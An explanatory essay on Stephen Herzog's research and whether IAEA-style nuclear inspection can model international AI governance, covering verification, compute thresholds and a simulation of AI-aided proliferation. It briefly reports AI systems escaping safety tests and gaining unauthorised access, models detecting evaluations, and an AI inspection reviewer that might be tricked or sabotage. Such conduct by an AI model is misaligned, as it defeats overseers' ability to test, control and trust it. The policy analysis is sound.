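# Stephen Herzog on nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI

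## The nuclear model and Herzog's question

Stephen Herzog studies nuclear arms control. In recent years he has also written about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the danger from nuclear and biological weapons, and how the practice of restraining those weapons might apply to AI. He works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a Middlebury research institute, and earlier in his career he was a verification official for the US government. His work bears on a proposal, in circulation since 2023, for an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The proposed agency is usually called an "IAEA for AI".

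Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on what the IAEA does, which differs somewhat from what the slogan suggests. Its inspectors spend most of their effort tracking nuclear material and little of it looking for bombs.

### How nuclear inspection works

Governments considered a more ambitious approach before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that the physicist Niels Bohr argued around 1943 that the scientists who had created nuclear weapons should take responsibility for controlling them. After the first use of the bomb, the US Acheson-Lilienthal committee proposed putting nuclear weapons under shared international control, but the plan failed to win support. UN negotiations eventually produced the NPT, which has been in force since 1970. It leaves nuclear technology in national hands, relies on promises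 and inspection, and is now one of the most widely joined arms control treaties.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep access to nuclear energy for peaceful uses, while the nuclear-armed members undertake to pursue disarmament. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, identifies this "grand bargain" as the basis of the treaty. The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out the treaty's inspections, known as safeguards, and also promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

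Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how nuclear inspections work. A state declares its civilian nuclear sites and the material in them. Inspectors visit at intervals, review the operating records, attach seals, and leave cameras running between visits. A broken seal, or a mismatch between the records and the material on hand, gives the inspection agency grounds to ask the government what happened. The agency cannot stop anyone by force, but it can make cheating riskier and raise the alarm, preferably early enough for other governments to act.

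States with advanced intelligence services detect some of what inspectors cannot see. They photograph suspicious construction by satellite, intercept signals, and often share the results with international authorities. Arms controllers call these methods "national technical means".

Most of this effort goes into fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, because every nuclear weapon needs it and its production is hard to hide. Enriching uranium, or separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel, takes large installations or gives off emissions that instruments can detect, and a secret plant is itself a warning sign. Weaponisation, the final stage in which engineers assemble a deliverable weapon, is harder for outsiders to see because it can happen in one small laboratory or several scattered ones. Allison and Herzog therefore name two tasks for monitoring: catching the diversion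 of material from civilian programmes, and locating clandestine facilities.

The early safeguards were much better suited to checking declared nuclear activities than to finding undeclared ones. This became clear in 1991 with the discovery of Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme, which safeguards had largely missed. Iraq had used undeclared sites and foreign suppliers, and even a careful inspector can find every item on a declaration correct and still learn nothing about a building that is not on it. In the early 1990s, the agency also struggled to verify that North Korea's declarations were complete as well as accurate.

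These two cases led to a major overhaul. Its best-known product is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA broader inspection authority, but only in states that consent to it. In *Nuclear Threats*, an episode of Middlebury College's New Frontiers podcast, Herzog noted that Russia, the largest exporter of civilian nuclear energy, does not require its customers to accept the Protocol, and he named Belarus and Egypt as examples. The discovery of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's illicit procurement network and Iran's covert activities later pushed monitoring further, towards open-source intelligence and advanced data analysis, so that each improvement, like the earlier overhaul, came after someone had evaded the existing system.

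Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Herzog thought that international policy had done "a reasonably good job", recalling in the same interview that John F. Kennedy had expected 15, 25 or even dozens of nuclear states. Besides inspection, he credited sanctions, export controls, guarantees of nuclear energy and financial incentives. He also called nuclear alliances one of the great tools of nonproliferation, because a country that trusts an ally's protection has less reason to want a bomb of its own. It is hard to say how much inspection contributed. Anyone who copies the agency copies only one part of a larger arrangement, and perhaps not the most effective part.

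The arrangement is also in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT review conference that spring ended without consensus for the third time in a row, ostensibly over language about Iran. Shaw, Herzog and Potter report in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that negotiators had also removed every mention of AI from the draft text. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to be rebuilt now that there are three nuclear "peers" instead of two. These are mostly failures of diplomacy rather than inspection, but a new inspectorate for AI would need the diplomacy first.

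### What an "IAEA for AI" would do

Under a similar scheme for AI, governments or companies might declare the data centres where they train advanced models, and inspectors would check that the declarations matched what was happening inside. Common standards would set which models need testing or a licence before release. Inspectors would also need something to count, as nuclear inspectors count plutonium. The most likely candidate is compute, the computing power from specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Critics doubt that the comparison holds. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is not itself a weapon and that it is harder than nuclear technology to stop others from acquiring.

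The idea took hold in 2023, amid the alarm and excitement that followed the first widely used generative AI systems. Its two best-known early advocates were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), leading researchers signed a letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA to promote the safe use of AI, and Altman suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI.

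That last suggestion is different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a US regulator that licenses American reactors and can refuse a licence. The IAEA has no licensing power, and it works across borders under agreements that states have accepted. People use "IAEA for AI" for both kinds of power, so some of the bodies described this way would be considerably stronger than the IAEA itself.

By late 2026 the proposal had gained considerable official backing, though not from the governments that matter most to it. On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories included the German chancellor and the Canadian prime minister. They called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release and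 asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Of these functions, verification most resembles nuclear safeguards. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. However, the British prime minister said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

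The day after the Dutch announcement, the heads of major AI firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also urged the United Nations to regulate what they were building, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). A week earlier, a candidate to succeed Guterres had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Guterres is leaving after a decade in office, at what *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls a critical moment for AI governance.

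Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, also thought such an agency unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. His assessment appeared in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), a Russian news report on the prospects of an AI counterpart to the IAEA. For now, the agency is only a proposal that a group of mostly middle-sized powers would like others to consider. If it were created without the United States and China, it would have no right to inspect in the two countries that lead the field.

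### Herzog's work on AI

Before his doctorate in political science at Yale, Herzog worked on arms control verification at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. He later taught and researched nuclear arms control at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and then moved to CNS, where he is a professor of the practice and directs the Vermont office. He also edits *The Nonproliferation Review*, the centre's academic journal. Much of his other research concerns treaty design, nuclear diplomacy and public opinion about nuclear weapons. He co-edited *Atomic Backfires* (2025), a book about well-meant nuclear policies that made matters worse.

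His writings on AI and neighbouring technologies are fairly recent, and he wrote most of them with other people:

- "NATO and Emerging Technologies" (spring 2024, with Dominika Kunertova) deals with the alliance's changing approach to military innovation. The 2025 article below cites it for the point that commercial incentives, largely indifferent to nonproliferation, drive the new tools.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), in which Allison and Herzog ask whether AI will do more to help states hide a weapons programme or to help others find it. The Society for Risk Analysis gave it a best paper award.
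- A June 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, presents the principles that came out of the Asilomar process, a series of meetings on AI and nuclear and biological weapons that CNS began that April.
- *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (July/August 2026), where Shaw and colleagues argue for seeking restraint before a technology has taken military form or become difficult to restrict.
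- "From Proliferation to Restraint" (2026), an essay by Herzog alone on how AI is reshaping the politics of weapons of mass destruction. The subtitle promises "a process-based approach".
- "How Nuclear Security Can Help Bring the US and China Together on AI" (2026) proposes a six-month pilot project in which the two countries would test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear materials and facilities from theft, sabotage and terrorism.

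### What he is asking

These pieces mostly address how AI affects other dangerous technologies. That question is narrower than the one behind proposals for an IAEA for AI, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve AI, inspectors and the word "nuclear".

Shaw and colleagues find two ways of thinking about AI risk too limited. One treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction, or of people losing control over their future. The other focuses on the "bomb in a cave", in which a terrorist group or a technically weak state uses AI to overcome the obstacles to building a weapon. They call the second fear legitimate, especially in synthetic biology, but do not want it to define the field. They suspect that most of the nuclear and biological risk lies somewhere between the two.

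The cases they describe involve more capable actors. A technically advanced state that wants the bomb might use AI to get past particular bottlenecks. A state that already has nuclear weapons might design more sophisticated warheads, or put AI into the systems that help its leaders interpret a warning of attack. In biology, AI combined with remotely operated laboratories might make risky design work feel routine. None of this requires an AI system to escape human control, or an amateur to do something that whole governments have failed to do.

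An agency for AI in general would have a wider remit. The 21-country statement cites AI systems that escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such an agency would be responsible for dealing with a model that broke out of its test environment and got into a company's network, even if no weapon was involved. The same incident would matter to Herzog's central question chiefly if it affected nuclear or biological security. The distinction is not sharp, since the first of the Asilomar principles is that AI must protect human survival, but it means that his arguments about warheads or pathogens do not automatically extend to the governance of AI as a whole.

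Herzog does not say what he thinks of an IAEA for AI in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* or in the *New Frontiers* interview, which mentions AI only in passing. The essay discusses the IAEA as a user of the technology, and suggests that digital replicas of sensitive facilities could help its inspectors prepare better questions before they arrive. Shaw and colleagues come closest to a verdict when they write that AI "fits poorly" with the older tradition of arms control treaties, which cap things that governments can specify and then check. That remark is about treaties, and Herzog shares it with two co-authors, so it does not establish that he rejects an AI agency. It is still relevant to the idea, because IAEA safeguards check a treaty promise about material that everyone can define and measure, and an AI inspectorate would need a promise that its inspectors could check in the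 same way.

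## Dual use, diffusion and verification: where the nuclear model stops fitting

Shaw and colleagues take only a few sentences to explain why they say AI "fits poorly" with the treaty tradition. States used the older treaties to restrain capabilities that they could "define, limit, and monitor". Negotiators could write down what counted as a missile, agree how many each side might keep, and find some way of checking. Shaw and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes, which nobody can count or ban as they would an object. If they are right, there is little for a treaty of the old type to limit or monitor.

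If a nuclear-armed state added a language model to the software that summarises sensor reports for its early-warning officers, the officers might read an ambiguous radar signal differently, but an inspector counting warheads would find nothing new. Shaw and colleagues think the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions people let it shape, all of which can change in an afternoon.

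The argument is strongest for the cases it was meant to address, where AI is part of nuclear or biological systems. It is weaker for the training of ever more powerful models, which takes place in very large buildings full of chips that can at least be identified. It also concerns only treaties that limit capabilities, and states have made other kinds. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrains dangerous manoeuvres but does not limit the ships themselves. An agreement of that kind could suit AI tolerably well even if the NPT is a poor model.

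### Dual use

Nearly every technology that states have put under arms control has civilian uses, so calling AI "dual use" explains little. Shaw and colleagues rely on a more exact account from Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 political science article, *Dual Use Deception*, which separates two properties that the term combines. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on things like physical size, the path of development and the speed of conversion. The second is integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy.

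Inspectors need to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, a close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. An inspector checking a commercial drone factory for armed drones may learn how its power systems work, or where the country would build weapons in wartime. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by these two properties and compared the results with the history of arms control.

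| Military and civilian uses | Role in the forces and the economy | Examples | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Mature long-range missiles | Limits, with few obstacles from the technology itself |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology | Limits, with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, aircraft | Limits, checked by national intelligence or restricted visits |
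| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems | Almost nothing |

A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for bombs, and the CIA warned in a 1957 report that a country with large reactors and processing facilities would need little further investment to start a weapons programme. Klyman and Piliero, by contrast, see hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear use, because a state can run its reactors without enriching to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Both descriptions seem accurate, but for different countries, since the line is clear where a state buys its fuel abroad and blurred where it makes its own.

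Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspection was acceptable because nuclear plants are separate from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against the nuclear industry, but they mentioned no risk to anything outside it.

A military AI system and its civilian counterpart might differ only in their source code. An inspector would therefore need access to their inner workings, which might resemble those of many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse that access. Their main precedent is the failure of talks on anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much. The failure is hard to blame on Cold War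 hostility alone, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted elaborate missile inspections in 1987 and 1991.

Still, the forecast for AI goes beyond the data, because the 24 cases are all weapons or weapon platforms, and AI as such is neither. The chemical industry also offers some encouragement. States agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections even though the industry is part of the whole civilian economy and its companies pressed to protect their trade secrets. However, chemical weapons had only a narrow military role. If AI ends up in most military systems, defence ministries will probably resist harder than the companies do.

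Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing such a technology might do better to police behaviour rather than capabilities. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for an influence campaign but is much less so for an engineered pathogen.

### Diffusion

Governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. A treaty binds states, so each government would first have to control companies that profit from moving quickly. Shaw and colleagues say the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, and they do not expect governments to regain their old primacy over such technologies.

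Those who trail the leaders in AI also gain more than they would from an unfinished nuclear programme. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in AI Frontiers that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises by degrees. A model somewhat behind the best is still well worth having. A control regime that kept rivals a year behind in AI would therefore achieve less than one that kept a country just short of the bomb.

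Copying makes the problem worse. A country that helps another to build a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, and intelligence services tend to notice. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, known as its weights. Klyman and Piliero see little that anyone can do to recall the file once a developer publishes it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the frontier were already free to download. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue.

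A developer can also learn from a stronger model without access to its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation, and ordinary customer access may be enough to do it. No chips or weights have to cross a border, whereas a country that wants plutonium has to produce it or physically acquire it.

The point is weaker for models that companies keep on their own servers, because these spread only if someone steals or imitates them. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

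### What an inspector could see

An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant can check more than the operator's records, because nuclear materials have unique signatures. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that routine inspections can detect even the tiniest traces, which makes it risky to produce bomb-grade uranium in a plant declared for reactor fuel. But the inspection cannot reveal an undeclared plant elsewhere, or how the government will want to use its fuel in ten years.

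An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and check the number against the declaration, but working out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher describes software that would classify the work from outward signs such as power draw, memory use and the customer's identity. That might be enough to enforce a simple ban on new training, which requires telling training from inference, the running of a finished model. Most realistic rules would draw finer distinctions. Power readings are unlikely to separate training a medical model from training a model to break into networks, so someone would have to examine the code and the data.

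One of Scher's proposals for protecting secrets is an AI reviewer that would read all of a company's code and report only violations to the human inspectors. This is a good answer to Vaynman and Volpe in principle, but the inspecting side would need proof that every required review took place and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. It would also have to trust the reviewer not to sabotage the process.

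An inspector who had the weights could test the model for dangerous capabilities. Failing to find any would be much weaker evidence than finding some, because no current method puts an upper limit on what a model can do and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Unlike a canister of plutonium, which can only be in one place, a model can be copied, and examining one copy would not show whether there were others.

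How much this matters depends on the rule. Mandatory testing before release, which the 21 governments called for in September, mostly involves known companies and declared products. Some developers are already moving towards outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They would monitor, among other things, how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. But Anthropic would be granting this access voluntarily, and a foreign inspectorate with a right to enter would be a much greater demand.

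A ban on certain kinds of research would be far harder to check. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and starts from a proposed halt to superintelligence, lists 28 possible measures, from whistleblower rewards to reviews of training code, though five are not verification in the usual sense. The hardest problem on the list is finding secret data centres. Nuclear safeguards faced the same problem with secret sites in Iraq, but a data centre can be much smaller. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have arrived at about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

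Scher considers two old tools, whistleblowers and intelligence services, the best ones against hidden projects. At present the number of people to watch is manageable, perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any staff, so fewer insiders will be able to report it.

Afina and Lewis go further than Herzog and his co-authors by saying outright that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. Scher, who considers more options and has three more years of research to draw on, remains uncertain. The evidence seems to support that uncertainty for declared sites, but pessimism for hidden ones.

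### Chips in the place of plutonium

Supporters of an AI agency can answer much of this well by conceding that nobody will ever track software and proposing to track hardware instead. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise sceptical of the nuclear analogy, compare these chips with enriched uranium because both are finite physical inputs. Chips would give inspectors an object to count, which is missing according to the "define, limit, and monitor" argument.

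*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several works that develop the idea. In one of them, Mauricio Baker studied the record of nuclear verification and concluded in 2023 that the difficulties with AI might be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if rules concentrate on chips and governments prepare the technical methods and institutions in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour control through hardware but note two limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find than nuclear material, and the release of trained weights can undo the control altogether.

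Export controls have partly tested the idea. Horowitz and Kahn noted in June 2025 that there were reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight US controls. They also expect Chinese firms to catch up in manufacturing eventually, partly because the controls give them a reason to try. They think such controls achieve little beyond delay. Smuggling alone does not invalidate the nuclear comparison, since A. Q. Khan's network evaded nuclear export controls for years, and governments kept and improved them.

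A more serious difficulty is that the computing power a dangerous model needs keeps changing. Physics sets a rough minimum for the fissile material in a bomb, but a better AI algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to algorithms and warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models. Anthropic had once called that figure a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

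The change would make an inspector's job harder. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40 per cent of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900. The larger installation would be hard to hide, but the smaller one would be considerably easier, and further improvements in algorithms would shrink it again.

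On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One reply pointed out that "most" models is not all, and that the very strongest may have used more. Two other considerations favour monitoring chips. First, the disclosure concerns single training runs, while a leading developer also needs many chips for experiments and for serving customers, and McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research. Second, many improvements work well only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A hidden team with a few chips might think of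 such a technique but struggle to find out whether it mattered.

Governments could probably use a register of chips to identify who was able to run the largest projects. They would learn much less from it about which projects were dangerous, and regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold they set.

AI companies have begun to discuss other things to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits tied to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the discussion and published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn much of what makes them useful. Developers could also game it. Nuclear inspectors have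 less trouble with this, because an operator who knows the rules still can't change how much a given quantity of plutonium weighs.

### Consensus and enforcement

Even perfect chip counting would leave two political objections. Ian Stewart, a colleague of Herzog's at CNS, made one of them in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (June 2023). He argued that states built nuclear safeguards because they faced an urgent threat, and that they will not act together on AI until they agree on what the danger is and that it is credible. At the time, he did not think anyone had established a credible path from AI to global destruction. Stewart goes further than Herzog by rejecting the IAEA model by name.

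Afina and Lewis took a similar view that month and complained that talk of extinction was distracting from harms AI was already causing. They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and audits, alongside an international body that would gather evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

Their reading of the evidence is now out of date, given the incidents that prompted the 21-country statement. Stewart's condition has held up better, because he asked for consensus and the two leading AI powers did not join that statement.

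Akash Wasil is friendlier to the idea in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). He values what a trusted inspectorate can find out but worries about whether anyone will act on its findings. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. That led to sanctions and eventually to the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016, which the United States left two years later. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia then blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. After the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the organisation did not open an official investigation.

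Shaw and colleagues make a related complaint that diplomacy by consensus discourages bold and timely action, but Wasil's cases are more troubling for an AI agency. The two countries that lead in AI both hold vetoes in the Security Council, so either could block the Council from acting if inspectors caught it cheating.

Wasil thinks agreements could be useful even if they eventually broke down, provided they gave researchers time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to learn how to build very powerful systems safely. Nuclear diplomats, who have watched several treaties lapse, would probably recognise this reasoning.

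### What the analogy is still good for

Despite these objections, Hatz argues against dropping the comparison altogether, drawing on 43 scholarly works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limitations, and many argue that copying any single institution would be a mistake. But the comparison has other uses that do not require the two technologies to be alike.

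The nuclear model supplies concepts for governing AI. Mutual assured destruction, for example, has inspired a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's systems. The nuclear literature offers a vocabulary for arguing about whether that would be stable. Governments also seriously discussed giving up a great deal of sovereignty in early plans for international nuclear control, and that precedent makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise.

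The failures of nuclear arms control may hold its most useful lessons for AI. Hatz cites work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in US dominance. An AI regime based on American control of chips would invite the same response from China. In another study in the review, Alan Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to suggest that engineers could make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart, and so easier to verify later.

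Hatz's selection of works probably makes the analogy look somewhat stronger than it is. The review leaves out works that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so it will have missed some people who considered the idea and dropped it. Hatz also finds more optimism about domestic safety rules than about international inspection. Reactor operators report incidents, carry insurance and have to satisfy a national regulator, and a government could ask much the same of an AI company without waiting for a treaty.

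## Whether AI weakens nuclear inspection itself

In a September 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, Allison and Herzog examine what happens to nuclear inspection once the inspected states have AI too. They are less sure that inspection will keep working than most advocates of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA, who take it for granted. They think inspectors are ahead today, but in their simulations that lead lasts about one to six years unless governments spend heavily on better detection.

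### Tools for hiding and tools for finding

Allison and Herzog use the term "proliferation-enabling technologies" (PETs) for anything that makes a weapon easier to build or a weapons programme easier to hide. Examples include 3D printing, computer-controlled machine tools and simulation software, but the most radical new one is the large language model. Much of the difficulty of a bomb programme comes from the need for tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Allison and Herzog think AI may eventually substitute for some of the experienced staff who have it.

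Detection-enhancing technologies (DETs) make hidden nuclear activity easier to find. Commercial satellites supply sharp images daily, and some newer ones can detect the heat of a working plant. Intelligence agencies use software to search trade, shipping and financial records for illicit purchases. The organisation that monitors nuclear testing uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. AI is also among the technologies that help conceal nuclear activity, so its effect on inspection depends on whether detection or concealment improves faster.

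Companies develop most PETs for ordinary customers, so progress doesn't depend on demand for nuclear weapons. A developer that trains a general model to be good at mathematics, coding and science will also give it some of the skills needed to design weapons, even though there is no market for an AI weapons designer. Allison and Herzog expect this kind of progress to follow an S-curve, growing near-exponentially at first and then slowing as the technology matures.

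Governments fund most detection, and they tend to do it after something alarms them. The United States built its first spy satellites out of Cold War anxiety, and the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program and A. Q. Khan's smuggling network fit the same pattern. So detection improves in bursts, with long periods of little change between them.

### The Relative Advantage Index

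Allison and Herzog put the race into a single number. P(t) stands for a would-be proliferator's ability to evade detection in year t, and D(t) for the world's ability to detect. The Relative Advantage Index is the difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

They start in 2025 with P(0) = 20 and D(0) = 50, so RAI(0) = −30. These values reflect a common view among specialists that detection has a comfortable lead, and the points don't correspond to any unit of measurement.

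The sign's meaning for a government depends on how that government might try to get a bomb. The article uses three strategies described by the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state that hedges builds up civilian nuclear skills legally and puts off the decision about weapons. A state that hides pursues the weapon in secret and hopes to present the world with a finished arsenal. A state that sprints races for the bomb openly.

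When the index is well below zero, hiding is likely to fail and sprinting is dangerous, so a cautious government hedges, perhaps with a small enrichment plant under inspection. When it is above zero, hiding becomes attractive, and a hedger may bet that nobody would notice a later switch to weapons. A sudden improvement in detection might persuade a hiding state to stop, or it might push that state to sprint before anyone can act.

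In one of the article's cases, AI progresses slowly. The evasion score doubles about every three years at first and cannot exceed 120, which gives P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)). Detection gains five points in year 3 and four more in year 7.

| Year | P | D | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 |

The inspectors lose their lead when P reaches 55, at year 6.27. The upgrade in year 7 is one point too small to restore it, and by year 10 the gap is wide.

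### From the index to a risk

To turn the index into a risk, Allison and Herzog need the chance of catching a secret programme at any given moment. They use

probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 sets a minimum chance of detection, because even a very good hider may slip up. The chance of detection falls from 89 per cent at an index of −5 to 55 per cent at zero and 21 per cent at +5. An earlier equation in the article has the wrong sign, which would make detection improve as hiders pulled ahead.

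They also need to know how often states attempt secret programmes. They assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, based on roughly ten technically advanced states, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in a given year. As a check, they count four secret programmes exposed since 1991, drop two that began before then, and get 0.06 a year. That is reassuringly close, although the count leaves out any programmes that stayed hidden.

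In the slow case, the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is 0.17, which gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one. This total depends mainly on how long the hiders are ahead, because the chance of detection drops sharply around the point where they take the lead. There are 0.05 attempts a year, and about 90 per cent escape detection while the hiders lead, so each year of their lead adds roughly 0.045 undetected attempts. They lead for 3.7 years of the decade, and 3.7 × 0.045 is about 0.17.

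The other scenarios vary how fast AI improves. In "Limited AI", models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which the leading models have since passed. In "Disruptive AI", the evasion score doubles every 25 months, the interval between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its o3 model. In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months, as some AI capabilities were already doing in 2025.

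Allison and Herzog run each of these twice, once with the usual detection upgrades and once with a "moonshot" of three much larger upgrades in years 1, 3 and 6. They then add opportunism, in which more states are tempted to try once hiders are about 40 points ahead, and the rate of attempts can rise as much as fourfold. The percentages below are the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

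| Scenario | Hiders take the lead (usual upgrades) | Usual upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Year 6.3 | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | Year 4.4 | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | Year 1.1 | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot works very well when progress is slow but barely helps when it is fastest. Under the article's equations, the hiders in the Transformative scenario pull ahead in year 1.4 instead of year 1.1, a delay of about four months. By the time the second big upgrade arrives in year 3, they are already more than 30 points ahead. Allison and Herzog therefore stress timing, finding that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does.

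### What they advise

While progress is moderate, Allison and Herzog would invest early in detection. They propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative that would bring together governments, the IAEA, the test-ban organisation and technology companies. It would fund prizes and prototypes, and have experts act as proliferators so that inspectors could prepare for new ways of cheating. Groups of willing states could try out new tools first. Treaties would need clauses, or standing technical bodies, that let inspectors revise their methods without a new negotiation. Allison and Herzog want verification bodies to behave "more like startups than bureaucracies". This may be optimistic, because organisations that work by consensus can struggle to agree even on a budget.

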